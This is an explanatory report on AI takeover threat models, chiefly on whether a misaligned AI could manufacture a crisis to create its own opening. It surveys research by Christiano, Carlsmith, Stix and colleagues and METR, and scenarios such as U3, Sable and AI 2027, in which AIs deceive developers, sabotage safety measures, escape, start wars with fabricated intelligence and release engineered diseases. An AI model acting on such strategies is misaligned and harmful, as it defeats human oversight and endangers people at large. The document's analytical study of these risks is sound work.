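# Manufactured Crises and Whether an AI Could Create Its Own Window of Opportunity

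## What are capability, affordances and opportunity?

A manufactured crisis is one that someone deliberately provokes, fabricates or inflames to gain from the response. The idea is old in politics and war, and is now also used in the study of risk from artificial intelligence (AI), where one worry is that an AI system might someday try to take power from the people who built it. Whether it succeeded would depend on what it could do (capability), what it had to work with (affordances) and the state of the world when it tried (opportunity), though writers on the subject don't use these terms consistently. An AI that could start or fake a crisis would not have to wait for an opportunity, but some writers argue as if it could only wait for a war or disaster to happen.

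An agent's capability is what it could do if it tried, given suitable means and circumstances. A burglar who has learned to pick locks and move quietly keeps these skills even when she is asleep or in prison. An affordance is a standing means of acting on the world, such as her copied key to a particular house, which works until the owners change the lock. An opportunity (or opening, or window) is a temporary state of the world in which an attempt is more likely to succeed than usual, such as when the family is away at a wedding and the house is empty. Each can partly substitute for the others. A skilled burglar without a key can pick the lock, and a clumsy one can manage if she has a key and the house is empty.

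### Abilities and the chance to use them

Philosophers draw a related distinction between having an ability and being in a position to exercise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates it with two equally trained tennis players. One stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball, and nothing prevents her from serving, so she has the specific ability to serve. The other has no racquet and is miles from any court, so she has only the general ability. Some philosophers explain specific ability as general ability plus something further, such as an opportunity. Others explain general ability as having the specific ability across some range of circumstances.

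*On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) starts from J. L. Austin's observation that "he can" sometimes means that he has the ability, sometimes that he has the opportunity, and sometimes that he has both, here and now. A British citizen who is bad at filling in forms is still "able to apply for a British passport". The philosopher Alfred Mele, whom Kittle quotes, is able to golf, but not while he is in his office, where there is no room to play. "This AI can take over" is ambiguous in the same way, so two people who disagree about it may only be using different senses of "can".

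Some general abilities can also be used in more circumstances than others. In Kittle's example, Marvin can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to one particular song, whereas Margot can do it while listening to any music. Both keep the ability in a silent room, just as Mele keeps his ability to play golf. But Margot will get to use hers far more often. This is one of several ways an opening can depend on the agent who would use it.

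This two-way split is coarser than the three-way split in the burglar example. The stranded tennis player lacks both a racquet, which she might own for years, and a court within reach this afternoon. Philosophers tend to put both under opportunity. For AI, it is useful to separate them because different people control them. A developer can give an AI tools and take them back, but can't decide when a war will happen.

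### How AI writers draw the lines

Capability is the easiest of the three terms to define. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin draw on philosophy to propose, roughly, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". They are concerned with general claims such as "Jian can hit a home run", not claims about a particular moment such as "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, likewise define capabilities as what a system can do under ideal conditions, which may be very different from what it does in practice. The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin's idea of "narrow" abilities provides a useful test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, these abilities depend only on an agent's internal make-up, so exact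 duplicates share them. By that test, two copies of an AI model have the same capability even if one runs on a sealed test machine and the other has a company's email account and the passwords to its servers.

The psychologist J. J. Gibson used "affordances" for things like the edibility of an apple or the walkability of a trail, but AI writers mostly mean something an agent has at its disposal. Stix and colleagues define affordances as "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world", following *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues. Their examples include access to the internet, the means to run code and the means to prompt other AI systems. They define permissions separately, as the authorisations a system has to use its capabilities through those affordances. An AI may have the technical access to read a social media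 site but no permission to post there. It may also have permission to post but no access to the site, in which case it can't use the permission until it gets access.

Taken literally, this definition of affordances merges two of the things the burglar needs. An empty house is surely an "opportunity for affecting the world", and so is a war. Stix and colleagues probably did not mean it so widely, since they list tools, accounts and connections. But the distinction matters when anyone follows their advice to limit affordances to those the task strictly requires, because a company can withdraw an email account but has no such control over an opportunity like a war.

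Other papers define these terms differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, classes a system's components and design as affordances and code execution as a capability, whereas Stix and colleagues class the means to run code as an affordance. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, uses the terms means, motive and opportunity. Opportunity there means whether a harmful attempt could succeed given the safeguards. For the burglar, that would include a faulty alarm, which may stay faulty for years. METR could therefore conclude, without assuming any outside crisis, that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged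 that the agents lacked the means to make such deployments highly robust.

The rest of this report uses "capability", "affordances" and "opportunity" as in the burglar example, and counts permissions as affordances. An opportunity is temporary, so a safeguard that fails for one night counts as one, while a safeguard that is always weak is part of ordinary conditions. There is no exact point at which conditions stop being temporary, and a war in its tenth year begins to look like ordinary conditions too.

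### Openings from outside and openings of one's own making

The wedding that emptied the house was exogenous, meaning that its causes lay outside the agent under study, in this case the burglar. Suppose instead that she telephones the family, pretends to be a nurse, and tells them that their grandmother is in a hospital two hours away. They leave at once. The house is as empty as it was on the night of the wedding, but this opening is endogenous, meaning that the agent caused it at least in part. It would still be endogenous if the grandmother really had suffered a small fall and the burglar only made it sound serious.

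The same distinction applies to crises. An exploited crisis is one that someone gains from but did not cause, while a manufactured crisis is one that its maker helped to cause. The burglar fabricates a crisis when she invents an accident, and inflames an existing one when she exaggerates a real fall. Other kinds occur in politics, including provocations, which are meant to draw a hostile reaction that can then serve as a justification, and false flags, which are staged so that someone else is blamed.

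Unlike waiting, all of these risk exposure. Exposure means someone discovers that the crisis was manufactured, and who did it, in time to stop the maker from gaining. If the family rings the hospital from the car, they turn round and very likely call the police, and the burglar ends the evening worse off than if she had waited for another wedding. If they find out the following week, it doesn't count as exposure in this sense, because the silver has already gone.

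### Three meanings of "independent"

The claim that opportunity is independent of capability could mean any of the following.

1. **Conceptual independence.** The two concepts differ, so that having one does not by definition involve having the other.
2. **Causal independence.** Neither affects the other.
3. **Statistical independence.** The two are uncorrelated, so that learning about one gives no information about the other.

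Conceptual independence plainly holds for the burglar. She may face a full house, and a house may stand empty with no burglar for miles. The telephone call does nothing to change that. But it does make the causal claim false, because she emptied the house by being a good liar. (Influence can run the other way as well: a burglar who keeps finding houses empty gets more practice.)

For the statistical claim some invented numbers help. Suppose that a house stands empty on 10 nights in 100, and that a burglar who does a convincing nurse could empty it on 18 of the other 90. Convincing burglars then have 28 openings in 100 nights and the rest have 10. If half of all burglars are convincing, the average is 19. Now pick a burglar and a night at random. How likely is it that the burglar is convincing and also has an opening? Someone who assumes statistical independence multiplies one half by 19 percent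 and gets 9.5 percent. The right answer is one half of 28 percent, which is 14. In general

P(capable and opening) = P(capable) × P(opening, given capable),

and only where the two are uncorrelated may one put the plain probability of an opening in the last place. Estimates of AI risk that multiply separate probabilities together need statistical independence, or else a conditional probability. Conceptual independence will not do.

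Skill and openings can also be correlated when neither causes the other, as they would be if resort towns had both the best teachers of burglary and the most houses standing empty all winter. Skill can also affect openings without producing a correlation. Suppose word of the nurse trick gets round, and wary families near a convincing burglar leave their houses empty on only 2 nights in 100. If her calls add 8, she has 10 openings, the same as her clumsiest colleague. The correlation is zero, though her skill has changed both the 2 and the 8. Something like this could easily happen with AI, since people have reason to guard a more capable system more closely, so a record showing no correlation would not prove that capability has no effect on openings.

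Affordances are distinct from capabilities, but a system's capabilities can help it gain more affordances. Sharkey and colleagues call the two "orthogonal", like the axes of a graph. In one sense they are, since a chatbot in cold storage keeps what they call its absolute capabilities even though it can't currently use them. But they also define reachable capabilities, which take into account any further affordances a system could get for itself from its current position. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided but succeed by browsing to an online calculator. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems may also manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances. Opportunity is likewise distinct from capability, but a system's capabilities could still help create it.

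### Misaligned AI and decisive strategic advantage

An AI that could create an opening would not necessarily try to. A misaligned AI, as the term is used here, pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment more broadly, as any propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. That definition covers an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack them, whether or not the threat reflected a settled aim. Misalignment is also different from danger. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model can break rules in an attempt to be helpful, and that a perfectly obedient one can help a criminal.

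A decisive strategic advantage is a position from which an AI, or a group of AIs, would succeed in taking over if it tried. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* stresses that this depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An AI with this advantage "can" take over in Austin's fullest sense, because it has both the ability and the opportunity. It might have the advantage during a war and lose it when peace came. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On first critical tries in AI alignment* adds that the advantage is a matter of degree. Each attempt has some probability of success, and successive AI systems may each be more likely to succeed than the last, with no definite point at which one of them gets the advantage. An opening therefore only needs to improve the odds enough for the AI to find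 the attempt worth making, even if success remains uncertain.

Suppose a misaligned AI has a given capability and given affordances, and under ordinary conditions falls short of a decisive strategic advantage. Over some fixed period, there is one probability that a usable opening arises if the AI waits, and another if it tries to create one. The second probability has to count against the attempt the cases in which the AI is exposed and ends up worse off than if it had waited. How far apart are the two probabilities, and does the gap widen as capability grows?

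## Which arguments about AI risk treat openings as given from outside?

Some of the best-known arguments about AI takeover cover only an AI that waits for an opening. In these arguments, a war or disaster occurs, and AI systems that had behaved well until then stop doing so. In other accounts, mostly fictional, the AI starts the war or releases the disease itself. The role of the crisis also varies between arguments, and a few don't depend on one.

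### Automated systems that fail together

The standard example of an outside opening comes from *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He wanted to replace the stock picture of one malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. The second half supposes that training produces some systems that seek to expand their own influence. Training does not weed them out, because doing the assigned task well is a good way to gain influence, so they score as highly as systems whose only goal is the task. They make themselves useful, and people come to rely on them in business, government and the armed forces.

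Christiano argues that people will at some point depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed at once. From then on, influence-seeking systems have less reason to behave well, because they care more about controlling what is left after a collapse than about pleasing existing institutions. He expects the collapse to come during a "period of heightened vulnerability", such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his account, a few systems fail in response to a local shock. Their failures enlarge the disturbance and push other systems into conditions unlike those of their training, so these fail too, and frightened people make the disruption worse.

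The crisis both starts the cascade and determines when recovery first becomes impossible, since that will probably happen in a bad year. Suppose, for illustration, that a country could recover from a general failure only if automated systems ran no more than 60 percent of its essential services in peacetime, or 45 percent in wartime. If the share is now 30 percent and rises by 3 points a year, it will reach 45 percent in 5 years and 60 percent in 10. During the five years in between, the country could recover from a general failure in peacetime but not during a war. After that, it could not recover in either case. If the chance of war is one in ten each year, there is a 41 percent chance of at least one war in those five years. A system able to start a war could create the opportunity itself during that period instead of depending on that chance.

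The outside crisis mostly affects when the collapse happens, provided that dependence on automation keeps growing. Christiano takes a similar view in the comments under his essay, where he worries about making "unity and stability seem like a solution rather than a stopgap". In the example, a country that kept the peace would gain five years. He also describes a route with no visible catastrophe, in which military leaders give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. He does not discuss who starts the war or the cyberattack, and his argument would still hold if one of the influence-seeking systems did.

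*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a later overview of the field, cites Christiano for "sudden cascading breakdowns", but lists them beside military coups as a form that an AI's move against humans might take when it judges that it has enough power to prevail. In Christiano's account, an outside shock sets off the breakdown.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) also treats war as an outside event, but one that contributes at an earlier stage. Its main hypothesis about loss of control is that wars other than those between great powers make people more likely to deploy misaligned or poorly controlled AI, or to give it risky affordances, at times when problems are hard to detect and fix. War therefore helps put these systems in place, rather than disrupting existing ones as in Christiano's essay, and they may well stay after it ends. The paper ranks this as the most speculative of its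 three hypotheses because there is little direct evidence on how conflict affects the chance of losing control of AI.

### Many AIs reacting to one shock

Carlsmith quotes Christiano's passage in a footnote to his essay on first critical tries, but he uses the shock for a different purpose. He divides decisive strategic advantage into four kinds, according to how many AIs have to act and whether they act together.

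| Kind of advantage | What would be enough for a takeover | How hard is it to prevent? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries, without help from other AIs | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong relative to any single AI |
| Coordination | A group of AIs tries together, and is able to coordinate | Harder, because people will probably rely on some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | A group of AIs all seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because keeping the AIs from communicating does not prevent it |
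| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to correct each attempt |

A takeover by short-term correlation seems to need a coincidence. In Carlsmith's example, one AI escapes from a laboratory and copies itself across server farms in one country, and another later does the same elsewhere, perhaps without knowing of the first. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with the first AI before the second gets going, but they may not have if the gap is only a few days. Why would AIs that have no contact with each other choose the same week?

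Carlsmith argues that a war, a natural disaster or some other breakdown in the social order may change the incentives of many AIs at once, by making a grab for power more likely to succeed. Each AI can notice this for itself, just as burglars who have never met can each notice a city-wide power cut. The AIs can then act at the same time without a secret agreement, which is why his argument needs the crisis to be public and sudden. His argument doesn't depend on what caused the crisis.

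He then adds a possibility that Christiano left out: one AI's visible bid for power might itself create the heightened vulnerability that tempts the others. They might also want a share of the spoils, or fear that their own position will worsen once people catch the first mover. The same opening is then endogenous for the AI that moved first and exogenous for those that followed.

The first mover may have wanted power for itself and caused the disorder as a side effect, which would not be a manufactured crisis in the strict sense. But an AI that understood the pattern could start a crisis on purpose, expecting other AIs to join in even though it could not contact them. Carlsmith does not make this argument, and mentions the first mover only as one of several reasons why AIs might act at the same time. Still, if any one AI can produce an event that all the others will see, separating AIs from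 one another offers less protection than it seems to.

### A catalyst inside the AI

Stix and colleagues use a similar phrase for something quite different. In their "state of vulnerability", a sufficiently capable AI has, or could get for itself, all the resources, affordances and permissions it would need to cause a loss of control once a catalyst appears. They compare this state to a fully assembled bomb that lacks only a spark. It isn't a temporary opening like an empty house, because it depends partly on the AI's capability, could last for years, and doesn't require a war or disaster to be under way.

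The catalyst is a malfunction of the AI, not a social crisis. It can be misalignment or what they call pure malfunction, where a system stops working as intended. In their example of a pure malfunction, which was harmless, older OpenAI models explained the word "distribute" when users asked about one very rare string of letters.

Stix and colleagues rely on the passage of time much as Christiano relies on a crisis. Nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction, so they conclude that "every deployment is a roll of the dice" and that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to loss of control. That conclusion assumes the risk doesn't fall fast enough. A fixed yearly risk adds up to near certainty over a long enough period, but a risk that starts at 1 percent and halves every year never adds up to more than 2 percent. They note that the risk changes whenever a system's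 capabilities, setting or access change. A war could therefore matter indirectly, if armies rushed AI systems into new jobs and so kept the risk from falling.

Stix and colleagues describe two routes into a state of vulnerability. On the human-led route, people put an advanced AI into a high-stakes setting because they misjudge it, want more from it or need to keep up with competitors. On the AI-led route, one or more AIs create the vulnerability, for instance by exploiting security flaws to reach resources that nobody meant them to have. This is the closest Stix and colleagues come to describing an AI that creates its own opening, but it is more like gaining access than manufacturing a crisis.

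We can't tell from the literature survey by Stix and colleagues how often other writers describe an AI creating its own opening. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. Two of the 12 fall under engineered pandemics and one under large-scale war. They sorted the scenarios by outcome because most involved several mechanisms that they could not consistently separate. As a result, a war that an AI starts as a step towards taking over could end up in the same category as a war that breaks out because an AI malfunctioned.

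### Stories in which the AI starts the crisis

Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025) is a story about an AI called U3, which develops misaligned aims while appearing cooperative. People worry about it but mostly set their concerns aside under commercial and geopolitical pressure. U3 becomes superintelligent, secretly takes control of its developer's infrastructure, sabotages safety measures and spreads to rival nations and independent networks. It does all this before using fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers. After the war, it releases engineered diseases.

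The purpose of the war is to neutralise human resistance. U3 already has extraordinary capability and many affordances when it begins, but governments could still fight back, so the war creates an opening. U3 also benefits from competition between companies and between countries, which it did not create and which had led people to ignore the warning signs long before there was any fabricated intelligence.

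Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a different story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to SuperSummary's study guide, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself from its developer, Galvanic, and gets the use of 2,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI. Sable is then stuck. It doesn't know how to make itself much more intelligent without changing its own aims. It can sabotage many of the companies building rival AIs, but it can't reach some military laboratories that have no connection to outside networks. It also can't kill everyone, because it still depends on human infrastructure.

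Sable's solution is to cause a pandemic that leaves the infected with cancers, so that it can choose whom to save. The authorities arrest a researcher, who blames his AI, but in the logs the AI repeatedly warns him against his plan. The outbreak gives Sable most of what it lacked. Soon every graphics processor in the world is running Sable-mini, a model that Sable secretly redesigned, to design a cure for each patient. After six months a tenth of humanity has died, including a disproportionate number of AI researchers, and labor shortages end all resistance to automation. Factories begin making robots. Three years after it left Galvanic, Sable finally understands its own workings well enough to improve itself safely, and it becomes a superintelligence.

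U3 manufactures its crisis after it becomes superintelligent, while Sable does so before. Sable uses the pandemic to get people to hand over affordances, which it then uses to gain capability, rather than to strike immediately. An opening of this kind need not make a takeover possible straight away, and what the AI gets from it can outlast the emergency.

An AI may not need a crisis to gain its opening. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, another well-known scenario, the United States uses a superintelligent AI to industrialise quickly and build large numbers of robots. The AI is deceiving its users, and it releases a bioweapon only when there are enough robots. An AI also causes a deadly outbreak in the Sable story, but in *AI 2027* the AI already has its robots and uses the disease only to kill the humans.

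The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked with the AI 2027 team, compares the Sable story with *AI 2027* in his *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares. He finds the Sable story needlessly dramatic. In *AI 2027*, as he describes it, people gradually hand the economy to an AI because doing so makes economic sense. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are still answering critics from 2005, who thought people would be too careful to do that, and that they included the hacking and the plague to "earn" the scene in which people do it.

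If Alexander is right, an AI that wants more affordances has little reason to manufacture a crisis, because it will get them anyway and waiting doesn't risk exposure. His objection is weaker for an AI in a hurry. Sable's competitors may soon catch up with it, and a gradual handover might go to one of them. The objection also doesn't apply to U3, which starts its war to weaken opponents and already has most of the access it needs.

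### What a story can show

A story can show that a sequence of events is coherent and help identify which steps the rest depends on. Alexander complains that Sable relies on an invented technique that makes it much smarter when it runs on more chips. AI in Context dropped that technique when it later retold the story in a 40-minute video, and it listed its changes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the video, Sable reasons in words, as current language models do, and runs as many separate copies. The plot therefore works without the technical breakthrough, which answers part of Alexander's complaint.

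Stories are poor evidence of how likely anything is. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in the book's online *Resources for Part II*, where they say that the Sable story is not a prediction and that a series of plausible choices soon adds up to an improbable path. If a plot has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole plot has about an 11 percent chance. They reply that many paths lead to the same end. Someone playing chess against the program Stockfish can't predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win.

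The chess comparison supports a claim about who wins, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that an AI would win by manufacturing a crisis, since different paths to the same outcome need not all include one. Yudkowsky and Soares also chose their plot partly for the reader's sake. In their answers to readers' questions about Part II, they explain that they wanted Sable's expansion to be especially slow and easy to understand compared with other plausible versions.

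Fiction tells us least about how likely an AI is to be exposed. In the Sable story, a distracted security monitor and some neighbours playing bagpipes on a dare help the virus to escape, and nobody traces the outbreak to Sable in time to stop it. The author of a novel or scenario decides whether the investigators succeed, and has a reason to let them fail, since catching the AI early would end the story. Counting these stories therefore wouldn't show how often real attempts would fail.

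Yudkowsky and Soares do have an argument that doesn't depend on the plot. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they argue that screening orders for synthetic DNA or securing the internet would not change the long-run outcome. Any channel through which a superintelligence can do good is also one through which it can do harm, they say, and it would find some channel that people had not closed, perhaps by founding a religion. This view makes openings a product of capability, the opposite extreme from waiting for a war. But the argument is strongest for a full superintelligence, and Sable becomes one only after the pandemic. It gives weaker support for Sable's success before then, when Sable most needs the crisis.

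### Why leave manufacture out?

In a reply to another commenter, Christiano explains that he keeps his scenario simple to describe failure under something like "business as usual". He wants readers to be able to separate objections to the existence of any risk from objections to aggravating factors such as war. If his argument required an AI that could start a war, anyone who doubted that ability could dismiss the rest. Stix and colleagues have a more practical aim and focus on settings, affordances and permissions because policymakers can act on these today. They do not try to estimate how likely any particular scenario is.

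An author might also leave out manufactured crises so that the argument covers weaker systems, since an AI might be able to exploit a war that it could not have started. This may be the cautious assumption for the earliest dangerous systems. But an AI might be able to start a crisis before it could exploit one. U3's war begins with false information, and an AI might be good at deception well before it could run a hidden industrial base.

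Treating openings as given from outside is easiest to defend when many AIs fail or defect without coordinating. Suppose 100 separate AIs would share equally in the influence freed by a collapse. An AI that started the collapse would get one hundredth of the benefit but take all the risk of being caught, so each would do better to wait for another to start it. This reasoning fails if the first mover can expect a much larger share, and it does not apply to a single dominant AI like Sable, which would keep all the influence.

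If an AI judges its chances well, leaving out its ability to manufacture a crisis can only make the danger look smaller, because the AI could still wait for an opening instead. But an AI that overrated its chances might try to create an opening too early and be exposed while people could still respond, so for that AI the omission could make the danger look larger. Christiano thinks that people may not manage a serious response to influence-seeking AI until they have had a clear warning, and a bungled attempt to manufacture a crisis could be that warning.

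## How can an opportunity depend on the agent who uses it?

An agent's abilities can affect its opportunities in at least three ways. A more capable agent may need a smaller opening (threshold), notice openings that others miss (recognition), and create openings itself, for example by manufacturing a crisis (creation). Creation is the strongest because it changes what happens in the world, not just what the agent can make of it. But threshold and recognition matter even if the agent causes none of the wars or disasters that occur.

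### Threshold and recognition

Whether an agent has an opportunity can depend on how fast it can act and what it has noticed. A burglar who needs an hour to rob a house has to wait until the family goes to something like a wedding, perhaps twice a year. One who needs ten minutes can do it any evening while the family walks the dog, but if he hasn't noticed the walks, he is no better off than the slower burglar. Neither burglar has any influence over when the family goes out.

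The same goes for larger disturbances. Suppose a country suffers 15 shocks in a decade, of which 10 are minor, 4 serious and 1 severe. An agent that can profit only from a severe shock has 1 opening. An agent that can also use the serious ones has 5, and an agent that can use any of them has 15 if it notices them all, or 6 if it notices only two in five. There are 15 shocks in every case, and nobody manufactured any of them, but the more capable agents have more openings because they are more capable. Conceptual independence remains, but causal independence therefore fails, and so does statistical independence unless something else happens to cancel the effect.

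"Opportunity" can also mean the shock itself, in which case all agents face the same 15 opportunities, whatever their abilities. An estimate that multiplies the chance of a shock by the chance of a takeover given that shock must then use a higher second figure for more capable agents. It would be wrong to count only severe shocks, because a weak system would need one, and then use the same count for a stronger system.

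An opening is by definition a better chance than usual, so an extremely capable agent that could succeed on any ordinary day might have hardly any. Similarly, a burglar who can rob a house while the family is asleep upstairs gains little from waiting until they are away at a wedding. The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe is close to this extreme. Openings matter most for agents that can succeed only under unusual conditions.

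Recognition also has limits. In *Politics and Uncertainty*, the political scientist Cioffi-Revilla quotes a letter in which Machiavelli supposes that someone wise enough to understand the times and adapt to them would always have good fortune. Machiavelli adds that there are no such people, because people are shortsighted and cannot command their own natures. These failings are separate, since a cautious general may see that the moment calls for boldness and be cautious anyway. Cioffi-Revilla thinks that analysis can reduce uncertainty in politics but never remove it. If so, even an excellent observer will sometimes mistake a false opening for a real one, and poor observers presumably do so more often. Better recognition may therefore lead to fewer attempts, with a larger share of them succeeding.

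### Bob the contractor

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, discusses how people might control an AI's circumstances, as opposed to its aims or abilities. They can control its options, meaning what it could do if it tried, for instance by keeping it off the internet. They can also control its incentives, so that it has no good reason to take a bad option that is open to it. For example, an AI that could impersonate a human might refrain if it knew that people would catch it and that this would set back its aims.

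His example is a contractor called Bob, who wants money for himself. The employer pays him, doesn't give him access to the company's bank account, and relies on the law and social pressure to deter theft. This works for a contractor with ordinary skills. But if Bob were better at hacking, he might get into the account without the employer knowing. If he were better at avoiding detection, he would have less to fear from the law. In both cases Bob has more chances to steal, though the employer has done nothing differently.

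Bob the hacker is an example of threshold, since he no longer needs anyone to leave a password exposed. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a proposal to make AI safer by building systems that care only about the near future, which would have little use for schemes that take a long time to work. He warns that the span of time "short enough to be safe" can change as a system becomes able to do more in it, so a weekend without supervision might be harmless with one AI but dangerous with a more capable one.

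He also touches on recognition, suggesting that an AI far more capable than people may consider options they never would and understand social dynamics they do not. He observes that an AI's own actions can change the world it operates in, which means its circumstances can't be treated as fixed. He makes this point to explain why developers can't ensure that a deployed system meets only the kinds of situation they tested, not to argue that an AI would create openings on purpose.

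Control can still succeed. Carlsmith concludes that security, monitoring and enforcement have to improve along with the most capable systems, and he expects that other AI systems could help. If the bank's defences improve as fast as Bob's skills, he has no more openings than before.

Which abilities improve also matters. Carlsmith points out that an AI skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, seems much less dangerous and could be just as useful for curing cancer. Such a system might gain very few opportunities as it got better at its job. Creating an opportunity probably depends most on persuasion, deception and an understanding of how institutions react. An otherwise narrow AI could have those skills, and Carlsmith's examples of dangerous specialists include one good enough at social manipulation to swing an election.

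### Opportunity and willingness

Scholars of international relations faced much the same question long before it came up for AI. Benjamin Most and Harvey Starr explained war and other behaviour by states in terms of opportunity and willingness. A state has to be in a position to act, and its leaders have to choose to. Opportunity in their sense includes a state's resources and its leaders' awareness of what they could do with them, as well as outside circumstances, so it already covers threshold and recognition. A country without ships has no opportunity to invade an island, however chaotic things become there.

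In 1995 Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Starr put this framework into the language of probability. They treated opportunity and willingness as both necessary, but allowed several substitutable routes to each. An enemy's civil war might give a state its opening, and so might an ally's offer of bases. Cioffi-Revilla (2014), in *Introduction to Computational Social Science*, sets out the underlying rules. Where several conditions are all necessary, multiply their probabilities. Where any one of several routes would be enough, work out the chance that all of them fail and subtract it from one. With *m* routes to opportunity, each with probability *p*, and *n* routes to willingness, each with probability *q*, this gives

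P(action) = [1 − (1 − p)^m] × [1 − (1 − q)^n].

Suppose that an agent has three ways to get an opening, each with a 10 percent chance of working in a given year, and two ways of becoming willing to use one, each with a 50 percent chance. The chance of at least one opening is 27 percent and the chance of willingness is 75 percent, so the chance of both is about 20 percent. If the agent's ways to get an opening become more reliable or more numerous, the chance of both rises even though its willingness stays the same.

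| Routes to an opening | Chance of an opening | Chance of an opening and willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Three, at 10 percent each | 27% | 20% |
| Three, at 20 percent each | 49% | 37% |
| Six, at 10 percent each | 47% | 35% |
| Six, at 20 percent each | 74% | 55% |

A lower threshold makes each route more likely to work, because a smaller disturbance is enough. Recognizing opportunities and creating them both add routes. Cioffi-Revilla proves that increasing each route's probability of working by a given percentage raises the overall probability more than increasing the number of routes by the same percentage. At probabilities this low the difference is small, as the middle rows of the table show.

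The result can't exceed the 75 percent chance that the agent is willing, however many openings it has. For an AI with no wish for power, the result would be zero. The formula also assumes that opportunity and willingness are independent. An agent's ability to create openings undermines that assumption, because only an agent that wants an opening will make one. As with the burglars, the calculation then needs a conditional probability, which gives a higher result.

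Thomas (2014), in *Uncertainty as a Condition for Change*, tested part of Most and Starr's framework on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict from 1985 to 2010. He argues that leaders on both sides often wanted to change course but risked losing their followers if they departed from familiar policies. He expected them to have more freedom to change when an outside shock, such as the 1991 Gulf War, created uncertainty or when the other side became unpredictable. Both kinds of uncertainty were important indicators of major initiatives, whether peaceful or violent. Of the 35 Israeli events on his list, 12, including the 2005 withdrawal from Gaza, came when Palestinian policy was highly uncertain, and only 4 came when it was unusually steady.

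Thomas calls the second kind of uncertainty "endogenous", meaning that it arose inside the conflict. In his account of Israeli initiatives, it comes from Palestinian policy, so Israel did not create the opening it used. He raises the possibility that one party might knowingly unsettle the other, but his four hypotheses don't test it. His results are better evidence that openings matter than that anyone made them.

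### Do agents find openings or make them?

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how issues reach the top of the American government's agenda, provides some of the best support for the view that openings come from outside. Kingdon found that big policy changes tend to happen when a pressing problem, a worked-out proposal and favourable politics come together. He called these moments policy windows. An election or a disaster may open one, and it soon closes. Advocates prepare their proposals years ahead and then wait for a window, as surfers wait for a big wave. Skill matters a great deal, because advocates need to spot the window early, be ready to act, and help bring the elements together once it opens, but the window usually comes from elsewhere.

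Scholars of protest have argued over a similar idea called political opportunity. For Meyer (2004), its key insight is that activists' prospects depend on their context. Ramos (2008), in *Opportunity for Whom?*, reports an argument by Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg that movements can also create opportunities by altering political alignments. For example, a march that splits the governing party may make the next march more effective. Goodwin and Jasper, in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, go further and find a "structural bias" in the whole approach that affects even which cases scholars study. If researchers mostly pick movements that arose when conditions were favourable, they will naturally conclude that favourable conditions come before movements.

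The concept of political opportunity can become too loose to be useful. Gamson and Meyer (1996) warned in *Framing political opportunity* that it was turning into a "sponge" that soaks up every part of a movement's surroundings, and might end up explaining nothing. Meyer and Minkoff (2004) analysed civil rights protest, the founding of organisations and policy outcomes in *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, and their results varied significantly depending on whether they defined opportunity broadly or narrowly.

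Arguments about AI could go wrong in the same way. If we count whatever came before a successful attempt as its opening, capable agents have more openings by definition, because they succeed more often. The claim that they have more openings is only interesting if someone could have identified those openings beforehand. The 15 shocks meet this condition, since an observer could list them and note their severity without knowing whether anyone had tried to exploit them.

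Business researchers disagree about where entrepreneurs' opportunities come from. Sharon Alvarez and Jay Barney compared two theories in 2007. According to discovery theory, opportunities exist before anyone acts on them, and entrepreneurs are the people alert enough to notice them. According to creation theory, entrepreneurs make their opportunities by trying something, seeing how customers and investors respond, and adjusting, and the opportunity doesn't exist until they have done so.

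*Effectuation Stories*, a text for would-be entrepreneurs, uses Starbucks to illustrate the creation view. Howard Schultz wanted to open Italian-style coffee bars. The founders of the original Starbucks refused to convert their business, but they gave him advice and seed money for a new company, Il Giornale. He then asked 242 people for funding, and 217 turned him down. *Effectuation Stories* concludes that Starbucks was not an opportunity waiting for someone to find it, and that without Schultz's actions there might be no mainstream market for premium coffee shops today.

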